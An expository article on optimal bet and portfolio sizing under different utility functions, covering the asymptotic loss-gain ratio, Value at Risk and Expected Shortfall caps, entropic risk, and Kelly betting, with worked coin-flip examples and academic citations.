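If *k* is 1.4, each dollar staked is worth 0.04 and she wants to bet without limit, but if it is 1.6, each dollar is worth −0.04 and she refuses to bet. At exactly 1.5 she is indifferent between all stakes. Giller's trader, who ignores profits above a target, is similarly all-or-nothing.

Her refusal at *k* = 1.6 doesn't contradict Arrow's result, because her utility curve has no single slope at the kink. Rounding off the kink would make her accept a small stake, but it would not give the bettor with *k* = 1.4 a finite best stake. If that bettor's marginal utility falls smoothly from 1.4 for large losses to 1 for large gains, a dollar is never worth 1.5 times as much to her after a loss as after a win, so a larger stake always raises her expected utility.

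A larger *k* means that it takes a better bet to cause the problem, but no finite *k* prevents it for every coin. With *k* = 2, she wants to bet without limit at even money on any coin that lands heads more than two-thirds of the time. With *k* = 9 the threshold is 90%, and with *k* = 99 it is 99%.

Hildreth and Tesfatsion give conditions that guarantee a best stake. If utility is strictly concave and marginal utility falls to zero as wealth grows, any bet that can both win and lose has exactly one best stake, provided the relevant averages are finite. As the stake grows, an extra dollar after a win becomes worth almost nothing, while an extra dollar after a loss becomes worth more.

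### The asymptotic loss-gain ratio

The kinked example suggests a more general test, which compares how bad a very large loss is with how good an equally large gain is. Choose the zero point of utility so that *u*(0) = 0. Baggiani and colleagues define the *asymptotic loss-gain ratio* of a utility function as the limit, as *y* grows, of:

|*u*(−*y*)| / *u*(*y*)

(They take the upper limit, in case the ratio keeps oscillating.) In the kinked example the ratio is *k*, and for linear utility it is 1. For exponential utility, shifted so that *u*(0) = 0, it is *e*^(*ay*), which grows without bound as *y* increases. With *a* = 0.01, a loss of $100 is 2.7 times as bad as a gain of $100 is good, and for $1,000 the ratio is about 22,000.

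To see why this matters, write the expected utility of staking *x* on the coin as:

*u*(*x*) × (0.6 − 0.4 × |*u*(−*x*)|/*u*(*x*))

If the ratio grows without limit, the bracket eventually turns negative, no matter how strongly the coin favours heads. But if the ratio never exceeds some number *K*, the bracket stays positive at every stake if the coin lands heads often enough.

Herdegen and colleagues prove this for bets in general. They call an agent *sensitive to large losses* if any bet that can lose becomes worse than not betting once she holds enough of it. If utility is concave over gains, an expected utility maximiser has this property exactly when the loss-gain ratio is infinite. Baggiani and colleagues then show that an infinite ratio guarantees a best portfolio in every one-period market without arbitrage, under mild technical conditions. When the ratio is finite, a suitable limit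 on measured risk can still guarantee a best portfolio.

A bettor with a finite ratio still has a best stake in some markets. With *k* = 2, for example, the best stake on the 60/40 coin is zero.

#### Steeper losses or flatter gains

For a concave utility function, the ratio can become infinite in two ways. Marginal utility can fall to zero as gains grow, as Hildreth and Tesfatsion assume, or it can rise without limit as losses grow.

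The second way is enough to set a finite stake, even for someone who is risk neutral about gains. Suppose a gain of *y* dollars is worth *y*, but a loss of *y* dollars is worth −*y* − 0.001*y*². The value of staking *x* dollars on the coin is then 0.2*x* − 0.0004*x*², which peaks at a stake of $250.

Utility can limit the stake without being concave everywhere. In *prospect theory*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose, utility is *S-shaped*. It is concave over gains but convex over losses, so a person who faces only losses seeks risk. Suppose a gain of *y* is worth *y*^*c* and a loss of *y* is worth −*y*^*d*, with both exponents between 0 and 1. The ratio of the utility lost to the utility gained is *y*^(*d* − *c*), which grows without limit as *y* increases only if *d* is greater than *c*.

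With *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.8, the best stake on the coin is about 81 cents. If we swap the exponents, the bettor refuses any stake below about 26 cents but accepts any larger one. Above that point she always prefers a larger stake to a smaller one, because large losses hardly hurt her more than moderate ones.

#### Spending the winnings in advance

Utility that flattens as gains grow may not limit the bets of an agent who can spend future winnings today. Herdegen and colleagues study this using the *optimised certainty equivalent*, in which the agent can spend part of an uncertain income in advance and values that spending dollar for dollar.

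Suppose a bettor values the first dollar of gains at face value, larger gains at their square root and losses at face value. If she can't spend in advance, her best stake on the coin is $1. Now suppose she bets *x* dollars and also spends *x* dollars today. If she wins, the winnings exactly cover what she has spent. If she loses, she is 2*x* dollars short. Her plan is worth *x* − 0.4 × 2*x* = 0.2*x*, so she again wants to bet without limit. She never values a large gain at its square root, because she has already spent it.

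Herdegen and colleagues show that utility rules this out for every bet only if the harm per dollar grows without limit as losses grow and the benefit per dollar falls to zero as gains grow. Exponential utility also meets this stricter condition.

### Asymptotic elasticity

The loss-gain ratio applies when an agent scales up a bet or a combination of finitely many bets. But if she has infinitely many bets to choose from, she may always do better by switching to another one.

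In 1999 Kramkov and Schachermayer, in *The Asymptotic Elasticity of Utility Functions and Optimal Investment in Incomplete Markets*, found the condition that prevents this. They consider an investor whose wealth can't go below zero, with a strictly concave utility function whose slope is infinite at zero wealth and falls to zero as wealth grows. The *elasticity* of utility is the percentage by which utility rises when wealth rises by 1%. The *asymptotic elasticity* is the upper limit of this as wealth grows:

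*x* × *u*′(*x*) / *u*(*x*)

The asymptotic elasticity is 0.5 for the square root and 0 for the logarithm. For a function that equals *x*/ln *x* at high levels of wealth, the elasticity is 1 − 1/ln *x*, so its asymptotic elasticity is 1. The elasticity is about 0.93 at $1 million and 0.96 at $1 trillion. The function's marginal utility still falls to zero, but extremely slowly.

Kramkov and Schachermayer study a class of markets that have no arbitrage and a finite upper limit on the investor's expected utility. They prove that if the asymptotic elasticity of her utility function is below 1, she has a best strategy in every market in this class. If it equals 1, they can construct a market in the class where she has no best strategy.

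As a simplified example, suppose an agent with utility *x*/ln *x* has set aside the money she needs and has $100 to spare. She can put it on any one of a series of lotteries. Lottery *m* pays 10^*m* dollars per dollar staked, with probability 2.3*m*/10^*m*, where 2.3 is roughly ln 10.

| Lottery | Prize for $100 | Chance of winning | Expected utility gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 3 | $100,000 | 1 in 145 | 60 |
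| *m* = 6 | $100 million | 1 in 72,000 | 75 |
| *m* = 12 | $100 trillion | 1 in 36 billion | 86 |
| *m* = 100 | 1 followed by 102 zeros | Practically none | 98 |

Each lottery is better for her than the one before, and her expected utility approaches 100 but never reaches it, so she has no best choice. With $200 to spare, it would approach 200, so each spare dollar is worth about one unit of expected utility to her, however many she has, as if her utility were linear. An agent with square-root utility, however, gains about 2.2 from the first lottery in the table, 0.14 from the second and 0.0003 from the third, so she has no reason to pursue the rarer prizes.

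In Kramkov and Schachermayer's own example, the investor can combine bets. If she starts with no more than a certain amount of capital, she has a best strategy. If she has more, she can always do better by investing that amount as before and betting the rest on an even rarer and larger prize. Kramkov and Schachermayer find this "rather puzzling", because an extra dollar in her hand would add almost nothing to her utility, yet an extra dollar to invest adds a full unit to the expected utility she can approach.

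Guasoni and Schachermayer (2004), in *Necessary Conditions for the Existence of Utility Maximizing Strategies under Transaction Costs*, explain that she can't skip to the limit of this series of bets, because the limit would be an infinite prize with zero probability, which isn't a bet. They also show that trading fees proportional to trade size don't solve the problem, since for any such fee they can design a market in which it persists.

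Limiting prizes solves the problem in the lottery example. If no one can pay out more than $100 trillion, she takes the third lottery. The problem therefore matters more for models that allow unlimited prizes than for real gambling, and the most common utility functions avoid it anyway.

An elasticity below 1 guarantees a best strategy in every market, but in a particular market an investor may have a best strategy even if the elasticity is not below 1. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions in the Problem of Optimal Investment*, Kramkov and Schachermayer (2003) look for weaker conditions that depend on the market as well as the utility function.

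Other work covers agents who can go into debt. Schachermayer (2001), in *Optimal Investment in Incomplete Markets When Wealth May Become Negative*, extends the theory to utility functions such as the exponential. Rásonyi and Stettner (2005), in *On Utility Maximization in Discrete-Time Financial Market Models*, study investors who trade on a fixed number of dates. They find that an optimal strategy exists if there is no arbitrage, the highest achievable expected utility is finite, and the elasticity of utility either stays below 1 for large gains or stays above 1 for large losses. An elasticity above 1 for losses means that a 1% larger loss does more than 1% more harm. The bettor who stakes $250 because only her losses are curved meets the condition on losses but not the one on gains.

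### Utility that falls to minus infinity

Even under these conditions, an agent with exponential utility can lose more than she owns. Logarithmic utility prevents this because it falls to minus infinity as wealth approaches zero. If a stake has any chance of leaving her with nothing, its expected utility is minus infinity, however small the chance and however large the prize. Not betting is better, so her best stake leaves her with some wealth in every outcome.

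The table shows the best stake for three bettors who each have $25 and can bet at even money on better and better coins:

| Chance of heads | Logarithmic utility | Square-root utility | Exponential utility, *a* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $5.00 | $9.62 | $20.27 |
| 90% | $20.00 | $24.39 | $109.86 |
| 99% | $24.50 | $24.99 | $229.76 |

The logarithmic bettor stakes the same share of her wealth however rich she is, and this share also makes her wealth grow fastest over many bets. On the 90% and 99% coins, the exponential bettor borrows and risks ending up in debt.

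The square-root bettor also keeps something back, even though her utility at zero wealth is zero rather than minus infinity. The slope of her utility is infinite there, so if she can choose her stake freely, the last fraction of a cent is always worth keeping. If the bookmaker will accept only an all-or-nothing bet of $25, she takes it when the chance of heads is above about 71%, whereas the logarithmic bettor refuses unless heads is certain. The logarithmic bettor would also refuse a one-in-a-trillion risk of losing her last dollar, whatever the prize, which seems too cautious.

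A bettor with logarithmic utility refuses to risk ruin, so she has a best portfolio in every one-period market without arbitrage. Her position can still be larger than her wealth. For example, if an asset can never lose more than half its value, she can borrow and hold almost twice her wealth in it without risking ruin.

At the other extreme, if an asset's returns follow a normal distribution, any stake, however small, carries some chance of a loss larger than her wealth. Every stake therefore has an expected utility of minus infinity, so she takes no position even if the edge is positive, and Arrow's result fails. Border notes that modelling borrowing or short selling will probably require a utility function that also covers negative wealth, which excludes the logarithm.

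The protection also depends on what the agent counts as wealth. Suppose a bettor has $25 in her betting account and $100,000 in savings. If her utility is logarithmic in the total, she would like to stake about $20,000 on the 60/40 coin. If she can bet only from the account, she therefore stakes all $25. Losing it would empty the account but hardly affect her total wealth.

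## Limits on measured risk

A firm that doesn't want to rely on a trader's caution can cap the risk of her position. It chooses a *risk measure*, a formula that turns the position's possible gains and losses into a single number, and requires her to keep that number at or below a set level. A risk-neutral trader then takes whichever permitted position has the highest expected profit. The cap limits her exposure only if the number rises above the set level once her position is large enough. With the measures that banks and insurers use most, whether this happens depends on what she can trade.

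### Variance

A cap on variance always limits exposure to a risky asset. A stake of *x* dollars on the 60/40 coin has a variance of 0.96*x*², so a cap of 100 allows a stake of at most √(100/0.96), or about $10.21. Doubling the stake in any asset with an uncertain payoff quadruples the variance. Baggiani and colleagues recount that the economist Harry Markowitz studied the problem with several assets in 1952 and showed that it has exactly one solution.

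Variance counts gains as well as losses. Suppose someone offers the trader a free ticket that pays $100 or nothing, with equal probability. She can't lose, but the ticket's variance is 2,500, so she can't accept it under the cap. Much later work therefore uses risk measures that never increase when a position's payoff improves.

### Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall

The two best-known measures of this kind both depend on a *tail level* *α*, a small probability such as 2.5%. If *Y* is the payoff, its *Value at Risk* is:

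VaR(*Y*, *α*) = the smallest *m* for which P[*Y* + *m* < 0] ≤ *α*

In words, it is the least cash that the trader must add to the position to keep the chance of ending below zero at *α* or less. If it is negative, she could take cash out and still meet that standard. *Expected Shortfall* is the average Value at Risk over all tail levels from 0 to *α*:

ES(*Y*, *α*) = (1/*α*) × ∫₀^*α* VaR(*Y*, *β*) d*β*

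Expected Shortfall is the average loss in the worst fraction *α* of cases. Suppose a position loses $1,000 with probability 1%, loses $100 with probability 4%, and otherwise gains $20. With *α* = 2.5%, its Value at Risk is $100. The worst 2.5% of cases consist of the 1% chance of losing $1,000 and another 1.5% chance of losing $100, so Expected Shortfall is (0.01 × $1,000 + 0.015 × $100)/0.025 = $460. If the largest loss were $1 million, Value at Risk would still be $100, but Expected Shortfall would be about $400,000.

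Value at Risk can also discourage diversification. Suppose a $100 bond loses $50 with probability 2% and otherwise gains $2. The Value at Risk of one bond is −$2, because the chance of default is below the tail level. If the trader instead puts $50 into each of two such bonds that default independently, the chance of at least one default is almost 4%, which is above the tail level, and her Value at Risk rises to $24. But her Expected Shortfall falls from about $40 to $24.

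In 2012 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, proposed replacing Value at Risk with Expected Shortfall, mainly because Value at Risk doesn't measure how large tail losses are. According to *On the asymptotic shape of quantile surfaces* (2026), the change is due to take effect in the European Union in January 2027, while the EU's rules for insurers still use Value at Risk.

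### The leveraged bond

Baggiani and colleagues use a simple market to show that both caps can fail. An investor can buy a bond that may default, and can borrow at the riskless rate to buy more. Suppose her wealth is 1, the interest rate is zero, and the bond defaults with probability 1%. It loses 50% if it defaults and gains 2% if it doesn't, so its edge is 0.99 × 0.02 − 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0148, or 1.48%.

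If she buys *x* worth of the bond, she finishes with 1 + 0.02*x* or, after a default, 1 − 0.5*x*. At a tail level of 2.5%:

1. The chance of default is below the tail level, so it has no effect on Value at Risk, which is −(1 + 0.02*x*). This falls as she borrows more.
2. The worst 2.5% of cases consist of the 1% chance of default and a 1.5% chance of the ordinary gain. Expected Shortfall is therefore −0.4 × (1 − 0.5*x*) − 0.6 × (1 + 0.02*x*) = −1 + 0.188*x*.

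| Exposure | Wealth without default | Wealth after default | Expected wealth | Value at Risk | Expected Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.50 | 1.015 | −1.02 | −0.81 |
| 5 | 1.10 | −1.50 | 1.074 | −1.10 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 1.20 | −4.00 | 1.148 | −1.20 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 3.00 | −49.00 | 2.480 | −3.00 | 17.80 |

A cap on Value at Risk allows any exposure, and a risk-neutral investor wants as much as she can get. An Expected Shortfall cap of zero limits her exposure to 1/0.188, or about 5.3, times her wealth. Even then, a default leaves her owing 1.66 times what she started with. The cap permits this because it only requires her average wealth across the worst 2.5% of cases to be at least zero, and in most of those cases the bond doesn't default.

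If the gain without default rises from 2% to 40%, Expected Shortfall becomes −1 − 0.04*x*, so it too falls as she borrows more. At an exposure of 100, a default would leave her owing 49 times her original wealth, yet her Expected Shortfall is −5. The cap fails to limit her borrowing whenever the gain without default is at least a third.

Few bonds this safe pay 40%, but Expected Shortfall also falls with every extra unit if the gain is only 2% and default is rarer, with a chance of 1 in 2,000.

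In *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures*, Herdegen and Khan (2020) call this kind of failure *ρ-arbitrage*, where *ρ* is the risk measure. The investor can still lose, so it isn't true arbitrage. They credit Alexander and Baptista with first recognising it for Value at Risk.

### Measures that scale with the position

Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall both double when the position doubles, a property called *positive homogeneity*. If one unit of a zero-cost position has a measured risk of zero or less, so do a million units, and a stricter cap on measured risk doesn't limit the position's size.

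Herdegen and colleagues point out that if a measure with this property rejects every losing position at a large enough size, it must reject every losing position at any size. A company held to that standard would need enough capital to make insolvency impossible, which would be very expensive for its customers. Herdegen and Khan prove that the only measure of this kind that works in every arbitrage-free market is as strict as the *worst-case measure*, which is the largest possible loss. A worst-case cap of zero would limit the bond investor to twice her wealth, but it would forbid any position in an asset with normally distributed returns.

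Positive homogeneity appeals to regulators because it seems to treat large and small firms alike. Armstrong and Brigo (2019) reply in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* that a larger institution should be able to manage its risks better, so regulators can reasonably impose stricter standards as it grows. Herdegen and colleagues also object on grounds of fairness. If large gains can offset losses in the calculation, a bank can satisfy the rule by increasing profits that go to its shareholders, while its creditors still face the losses.

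### The either-or theorem

According to Baggiani and colleagues, whether a capped investor has a best portfolio whatever the market offers depends on sensitivity to large losses, a property that both utility functions and risk measures can have. A risk measure is sensitive to large losses if the measured risk of any position that can lose money becomes positive once the position is large enough.

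They prove that, under mild conditions, a best portfolio exists in every one-period market without arbitrage if and only if at least one of the utility function and the risk measure is sensitive to large losses. If neither is, then in some market without arbitrage the investor can stay within the cap and push her utility as close as she likes to its upper limit, or raise it without bound if it has no upper limit.

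If the maximiser could enlarge her portfolio forever without exceeding the cap on measured risk, some zero-cost combination of assets would have a measured risk of zero or less at every size. But without arbitrage that combination can lose money, so a sensitive risk measure would give it a positive risk once it was large enough. She therefore cannot enlarge her portfolio forever under the cap.

Baggiani and colleagues classify the standard combinations as follows. For S-shaped utility, *c* is the exponent on gains and *d* the exponent on losses.

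| Cap on | Linear utility | S-shaped, *c* ≥ *d* | S-shaped, *c* < *d* | Logarithmic, power or exponential utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Value at Risk | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expected Shortfall | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Entropic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that a best portfolio exists in every market without arbitrage. The first three rows are identical. The investor doesn't need a cap if the utility function makes large losses bad enough, as it does when the asymptotic loss-gain ratio is infinite. Otherwise, neither a Value at Risk cap nor an Expected Shortfall cap can guarantee a best portfolio in every such market.

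#### Why entropic risk passes

The entropic risk measure is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility with its sign reversed. For a payoff *Y* and risk aversion *a*, the formula in *Set risk measures* (2024) is:

(1/*a*) × ln E[*e*^(−*aY*)]

Suppose each unit of a position loses at least *ℓ* dollars with probability *q*. The expected value in the formula is then at least *q* × *e*^(*axℓ*) for *x* units, so the measured risk is at least:

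*xℓ* − (1/*a*) × ln(1/*q*)

The first term grows with the position. The second depends on how rare the loss is, but not on the position's size, so a large enough position always has positive risk. Gains can't prevent this, because the exponential of a large gain is close to zero and can't fall below it.

With *a* = 1, an entropic cap of zero limits exposure to the leveraged bond to about 10.5 when the bond gains 2%. A gain of 40%, which made the Expected Shortfall cap useless, raises this limit only to about 11.2. With *a* = 10, the limit is about 2.9 for both gains.

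The measure has a serious practical drawback. If very large losses are too likely, as in many fat-tailed models of returns, the expected value in the formula is infinite for any position, however small, so the cap rules out the asset altogether.

Baggiani and colleagues also describe repairs to the familiar measures. One of them, *Adjusted Expected Shortfall*, checks every tail level instead of just one and allows a larger shortfall at more extreme levels. Suppose the bond investor's Expected Shortfall must be at most 0 at the 2.5% level and at most 1 at the 1% level. The bond always defaults in the worst 1% of cases, so the 1% limit caps her exposure at 4, however much the bond gains otherwise. The measure works in every market only if the allowance is finite at every tail level, because otherwise she can choose a bet with rarer losses.

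### Normal returns

For normally distributed returns, the two standard caps work unless the edge is very large compared with the risk. Suppose each unit has edge *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. A normal variable falls more than 1.96 standard deviations below its mean 2.5% of the time, and its average in those cases is 2.34 standard deviations below the mean. For *x* units at that tail level:

- Value at Risk is *x* × (1.96*σ* − *μ*).
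- Expected Shortfall is *x* × (2.34*σ* − *μ*).

Each measure rises with the position only if the bracket is positive. The Value at Risk cap therefore fails when the Sharpe ratio, *μ*/*σ*, is 1.96 or more, and the Expected Shortfall cap fails when it is 2.34 or more. The general thresholds of Baggiani and colleagues are −Φ⁻¹(*α*) for Value at Risk and *φ*(Φ⁻¹(*α*))/*α* for Expected Shortfall, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and *φ* its density. They give the same figures:

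| Tail level | Value at Risk fails from a Sharpe ratio of | Expected Shortfall fails from a Sharpe ratio of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.06 |
| 2.5% | 1.96 | 2.34 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 |

For a share with an edge of $2 and a standard deviation of $20, a Value at Risk cap of $1,000 allows about 27 shares, and an Expected Shortfall cap of $1,000 allows about 22. If the edge rose to $20, the Value at Risk cap would allow 52 shares, and at $38 it would allow more than 800. The Value at Risk cap loosens faster and faster as the edge grows, and at an edge of about $39.20 it no longer limits the number of shares.

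With several assets, the relevant Sharpe ratio is the highest that any combination of them can achieve. Combining 385 uncorrelated shares like this one would raise the ratio from 0.1 to just above 1.96, though real shares tend to fall together. Armstrong and Brigo consider a ratio of 2.67 unrealistic for investments held for a year or less. Herdegen and Khan give an example of a market where the highest ratio is 2.5. Expected Shortfall fails there at any tail level from about 1.6% upwards, including the 2.5% in the Basel rules.

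### Traders who barely mind a catastrophe

The normal model leaves out options, which let a trader sell protection against rare events. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, study traders with S-shaped utility, for whom making a huge loss larger does little extra harm. They argue that such preferences need not be irrational, because a trader who brings down her bank loses her job and perhaps her reputation but does not have to cover the bank's losses.

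They assume a *complete market*, in which she can buy or sell any payoff at a known price. In many standard models of this kind, including the Black–Scholes model of option prices, she can get as close as she likes to the upper limit of her utility function, with or without an Expected Shortfall cap.

She does this by accepting a huge loss in a tiny fraction of cases in exchange for a gain in all the others. Suppose she sells a promise to pay out after a stock market crash, and keeps the average payout at $1 by promising a larger payout for a less likely crash. The table uses the Black–Scholes model with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and an interest rate of zero. The trader counts a loss as its square root, and the risk manager counts it as its square.

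| Chance of paying | Payment | Price she receives | Average harm to the trader | Average harm to the risk manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 | $3.39 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $6.43 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 million | $10.50 | 0.001 | 1 million |

Buyers pay more for each dollar of average payout when the crash is more extreme, while the trader minds the loss less than they do. Each of the three promises adds $40 to Expected Shortfall at the 2.5% level. Once a promise sells for more than $40, she can use the money to buy gains that offset this increase, then repeat the whole trade at any scale.

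With these numbers, however, the price reaches $40 only for a crash with a probability of about 1 in 30 trillion, and she would have to promise hundreds of billions of dollars for every dollar of gain, a promise nobody would believe. Armstrong and Brigo accept that complete markets are an idealisation, and expect the "infinitely bad" results to be merely very bad in practice. They still think risk managers who rely on Expected Shortfall should explain which features of real markets make it work.

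Their 2019 paper tests the idea on real buying and selling prices for options on the S&P 500 share index on five days in February 2014. On all five days, they found portfolios that cost nothing and had no measured risk but could make money, even at tail levels well below 1%, so an Expected Shortfall cap at 1% or 2.5% would have failed. This is better evidence than the Black–Scholes example, but it depends on their models of how the index would move. In one model, the lowest tail level at which the cap failed was 0.19% in one simulation and below 0.01% in another for the same day. They also assume that a trader can buy unlimited quantities at the quoted price.

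#### Limits that work better

Armstrong and Brigo propose capping the average harm to the risk manager, using a utility function that makes large losses disproportionately bad. In the table, the average harm rises from 100 to 1 million as the crash becomes rarer, so this cap would soon stop the trader. They prove that when finitely many assets can be traded without limit at fixed prices, such a cap fails only if there is true arbitrage. The risk manager's utility can be very close to linear, provided the harm per dollar lost grows without bound as losses grow.

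Checking the position more often may also help. The results for S-shaped traders concern a limit that applies once, over the whole period. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) says that the results are very different when the limit applies throughout trading. Armstrong and Brigo cite similar work on traders with ordinary risk aversion. A Value at Risk limit applied once can increase these traders' largest losses, because they satisfy it by cutting moderate losses and accepting bigger ones in the worst cases. The limit works better when the firm recalculates Value at Risk as conditions change.

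### Judging a cap in a particular market

Baggiani and colleagues' theorem requires a risk measure to work in every market without arbitrage, but an investor trades in only one, where a cap on Value at Risk or Expected Shortfall may still work. They don't conclude that these two measures are unsuitable. The investor can check in advance whether the cap will work. If returns are normal, for example, she only has to compare the highest available Sharpe ratio with the threshold.

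A cap on measured risk can work even if it leaves some positions unlimited, provided the trader doesn't want them. In one example, a bet wins $2 per unit with probability 0.4 and loses $1 per unit with probability 0.6, and the trader's Value at Risk is capped at $10, measured at the unusually high tail level of 50%. Backing the bet loses more than half the time, so the cap allows at most 10 units. Taking the other side loses only 40% of the time, so the cap allows any amount, but a risk-neutral trader stays away because she would expect to lose $0.20 per unit. She backs 10 units and expects to make $2.

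This defence is more useful to an investor than to a regulator, who usually sets the same limit for many firms without knowing what they will be able to trade. Armstrong and Brigo object that regulators shouldn't have to rely on market conditions for a cap to work. A firm could stop the bond investor at once by adding a fixed limit on leverage, but then the leverage limit would be restraining the investor, rather than the cap on measured risk.

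Herdegen and colleagues find that, in any market, an Expected Shortfall cap limits the size of a position that can lose and has a zero or negative edge, because the Expected Shortfall of such a position is always positive. Value at Risk lacks this property. A position that never gains and loses everything with probability 1% has a Value at Risk of zero at the 2.5% level, whatever its size. An Expected Shortfall cap can restrain a borrower with limited liability who wants to take a bet with a negative edge. But a risk-neutral trader who bears her own losses would refuse that bet anyway, and only positions with a positive edge can grow without limit under the cap.

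## Repeated bets and the growth of wealth

An agent who can stake her winnings on repeated bets has to decide how much of her wealth to risk each time. A risk-neutral player who starts with $25 and cannot borrow stakes everything on every flip of the 60/40 coin, and she almost certainly ends up with nothing.

### Staking everything every time

On the last flip, each dollar she stakes adds 20 cents to her expected wealth, however much she has, so she stakes it all. Each dollar she holds just before that flip is therefore worth $1.20 to her. So in the round before, she again wants as much money as possible on average and stakes everything, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. After *n* rounds her expected wealth is 1.2ⁿ times what she started with, but she has any money left only if every flip landed heads.

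| Rounds | Expected wealth | Chance of having anything | Wealth if every flip lands heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | 60% | $50 |
| 5 | $62 | 7.8% | $800 |
| 10 | $155 | 0.6% | $25,600 |
| 20 | $958 | 1 in 27,000 | $26 million |

After ten rounds her expected wealth is 6.2 times her original $25, all of it from a 0.6% chance of $25,600.

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, described this case in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), the paper that started the modern study of repeated betting. Kelly notes that a gambler who bets his entire capital each time maximises its expected value, but that this "would be little comfort", because he would probably be broke after many bets and would be broke with probability one if he went on forever. Ferguson calls the strategy "silly" in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, which works through 20 days of betting on a coin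 that wins two-thirds of the time. The all-in bettor's expected wealth is 315 times her starting money, and her chance of ending with nothing is 99.97%.

A committed risk-neutral player can reply that she has already weighed the likely ruin against the unlikely fortune. For a fixed number of rounds, her plan is consistent and, by her own standard, the best one. If the number of rounds is unlimited, she has no best plan, because staking everything for *n* rounds and then stopping is always worse than doing so for *n* + 1 rounds, and never stopping leaves her with nothing. This is the same problem as the EverBetter Wine. Her budget limits each stake but doesn't determine when she should stop.

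She may even stake everything on a bet with no edge. In one of Ferguson's examples, the bettor has two rounds to play and can bet only on heads. She doesn't know the coin's chance of heads, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so her first bet is fair. If the first toss is heads, the chance of a second head rises to two-thirds, and a dollar is worth $1.33 because she can bet it again. If it is tails, she won't bet again, and a dollar is worth only $1. Staking everything in the first round multiplies her money by 1.33 on average, while sitting out that round multiplies it by only 1.17.

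### The Kelly fraction

Kelly's alternative is to stake the same share *f* of current wealth each time. Each win multiplies wealth by 1 + *f* and each loss by 1 − *f*, so *W* wins and *L* losses multiply it by:

(1 + *f*)^*W* × (1 − *f*)^*L*

The order of the wins and losses makes no difference. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and dividing by the number of rounds gives the average growth rate. Over a long series of flips, the share of heads settles at 0.6, so the growth rate settles at:

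*g*(*f*) = 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*)

The share that maximises this is the *Kelly fraction*:

1. The slope of *g* is 0.6/(1 + *f*) − 0.4/(1 − *f*).
2. It is zero when 0.6 × (1 − *f*) = 0.4 × (1 + *f*).
3. So *f* = 0.2.

The player should stake 20% of her wealth, the same fraction that the one-period first-order condition gives for logarithmic utility. Her growth rate is then 0.0201, or about 2% a round.

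| Share staked | Long-run growth per round | Median wealth after 100 rounds | Expected wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $113 | $181 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $187 | $1,263 |
| 30% | 1.5% | $109 | $8,483 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $20 | $54,994 |
| 100% | −100% | $0 | $2.1 billion |

A player who stakes 40% gains 8% a round on average, yet her wealth shrinks in the long run. A win followed by a loss multiplies it by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and she doesn't win quite often enough to make up for this. Long-run growth falls to zero at a stake of about 39%. According to Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, a player who stakes less than such a threshold eventually sees her wealth pass any given amount and stay above it, while the wealth of one who stakes more dwindles towards zero, even though every bet has a positive edge. Exactly at the threshold,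 her wealth swings forever between values close to zero and arbitrarily high values.

For a bet that wins *b* dollars per dollar staked, the Kelly fraction is the edge divided by *b*. A bet that pays even money and wins 57% of the time has an edge of 14 cents per dollar, as does a bet that pays 5 to 1 and wins 19% of the time. A Kelly bettor stakes 14% of wealth on the first and 2.8% on the second, whereas a risk-neutral bettor is indifferent between the two.

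Kelly was studying communication. He imagined a gambler who gets early tips on baseball results over an unreliable wire, and proved that, at fair odds, the gambler's highest possible growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. If the tips are right 60% of the time and the bets pay even money, that rate is 0.029 bits per game, which is the same 2% growth as in the coin example.

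He also found that if the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler can reach the right stake by ignoring the odds and betting all his money every time, dividing it among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. On the coin, the gambler would put 60% of his wealth on heads and 40% on tails. The bet on tails cancels an equal amount of the bet on heads, leaving a net 20% on heads.

### Fractional Kelly

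Kelly betting causes large swings in wealth. By Thorp's approximation, a bettor who stakes 20% of their wealth on each toss of the coin has about a 49% chance of ever falling to half their starting wealth, while one who stakes 10% has about a 12% chance. Many gamblers and investors therefore use *fractional Kelly*, staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount.

They give up surprisingly little growth. When stakes are small, the growth rate on an even-money bet with edge *μ* is roughly:

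*μf* − ½*f*²

This curve is flat near its peak. Half the Kelly stake gives three-quarters of the maximum growth, and twice the Kelly stake gives about none. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, reports figures for a blackjack player with a 2% edge:

| Stake relative to Kelly | Chance of doubling wealth before halving it | Growth relative to Kelly |
|---|---|---|
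| 0.2 | 99.8% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 75% |
| 1 | 67% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |

Half Kelly and one-and-a-half times Kelly grow equally fast, but the smaller stake is much safer.

The other reason to hold back is that real bettors have to estimate the odds. If the player believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and the true figure is 55%, her 20% stake is twice what it should be and her wealth slowly shrinks. A half-Kelly bettor who makes the same mistake stakes 10%, which is the right amount. When Thorp tested a sports betting system in 1994 with a bankroll of $50,000, he used low estimates of the edge for this reason. The system won $123,000 in 101 days of betting, although part of this was probably luck, since the model had predicted about $89,000.

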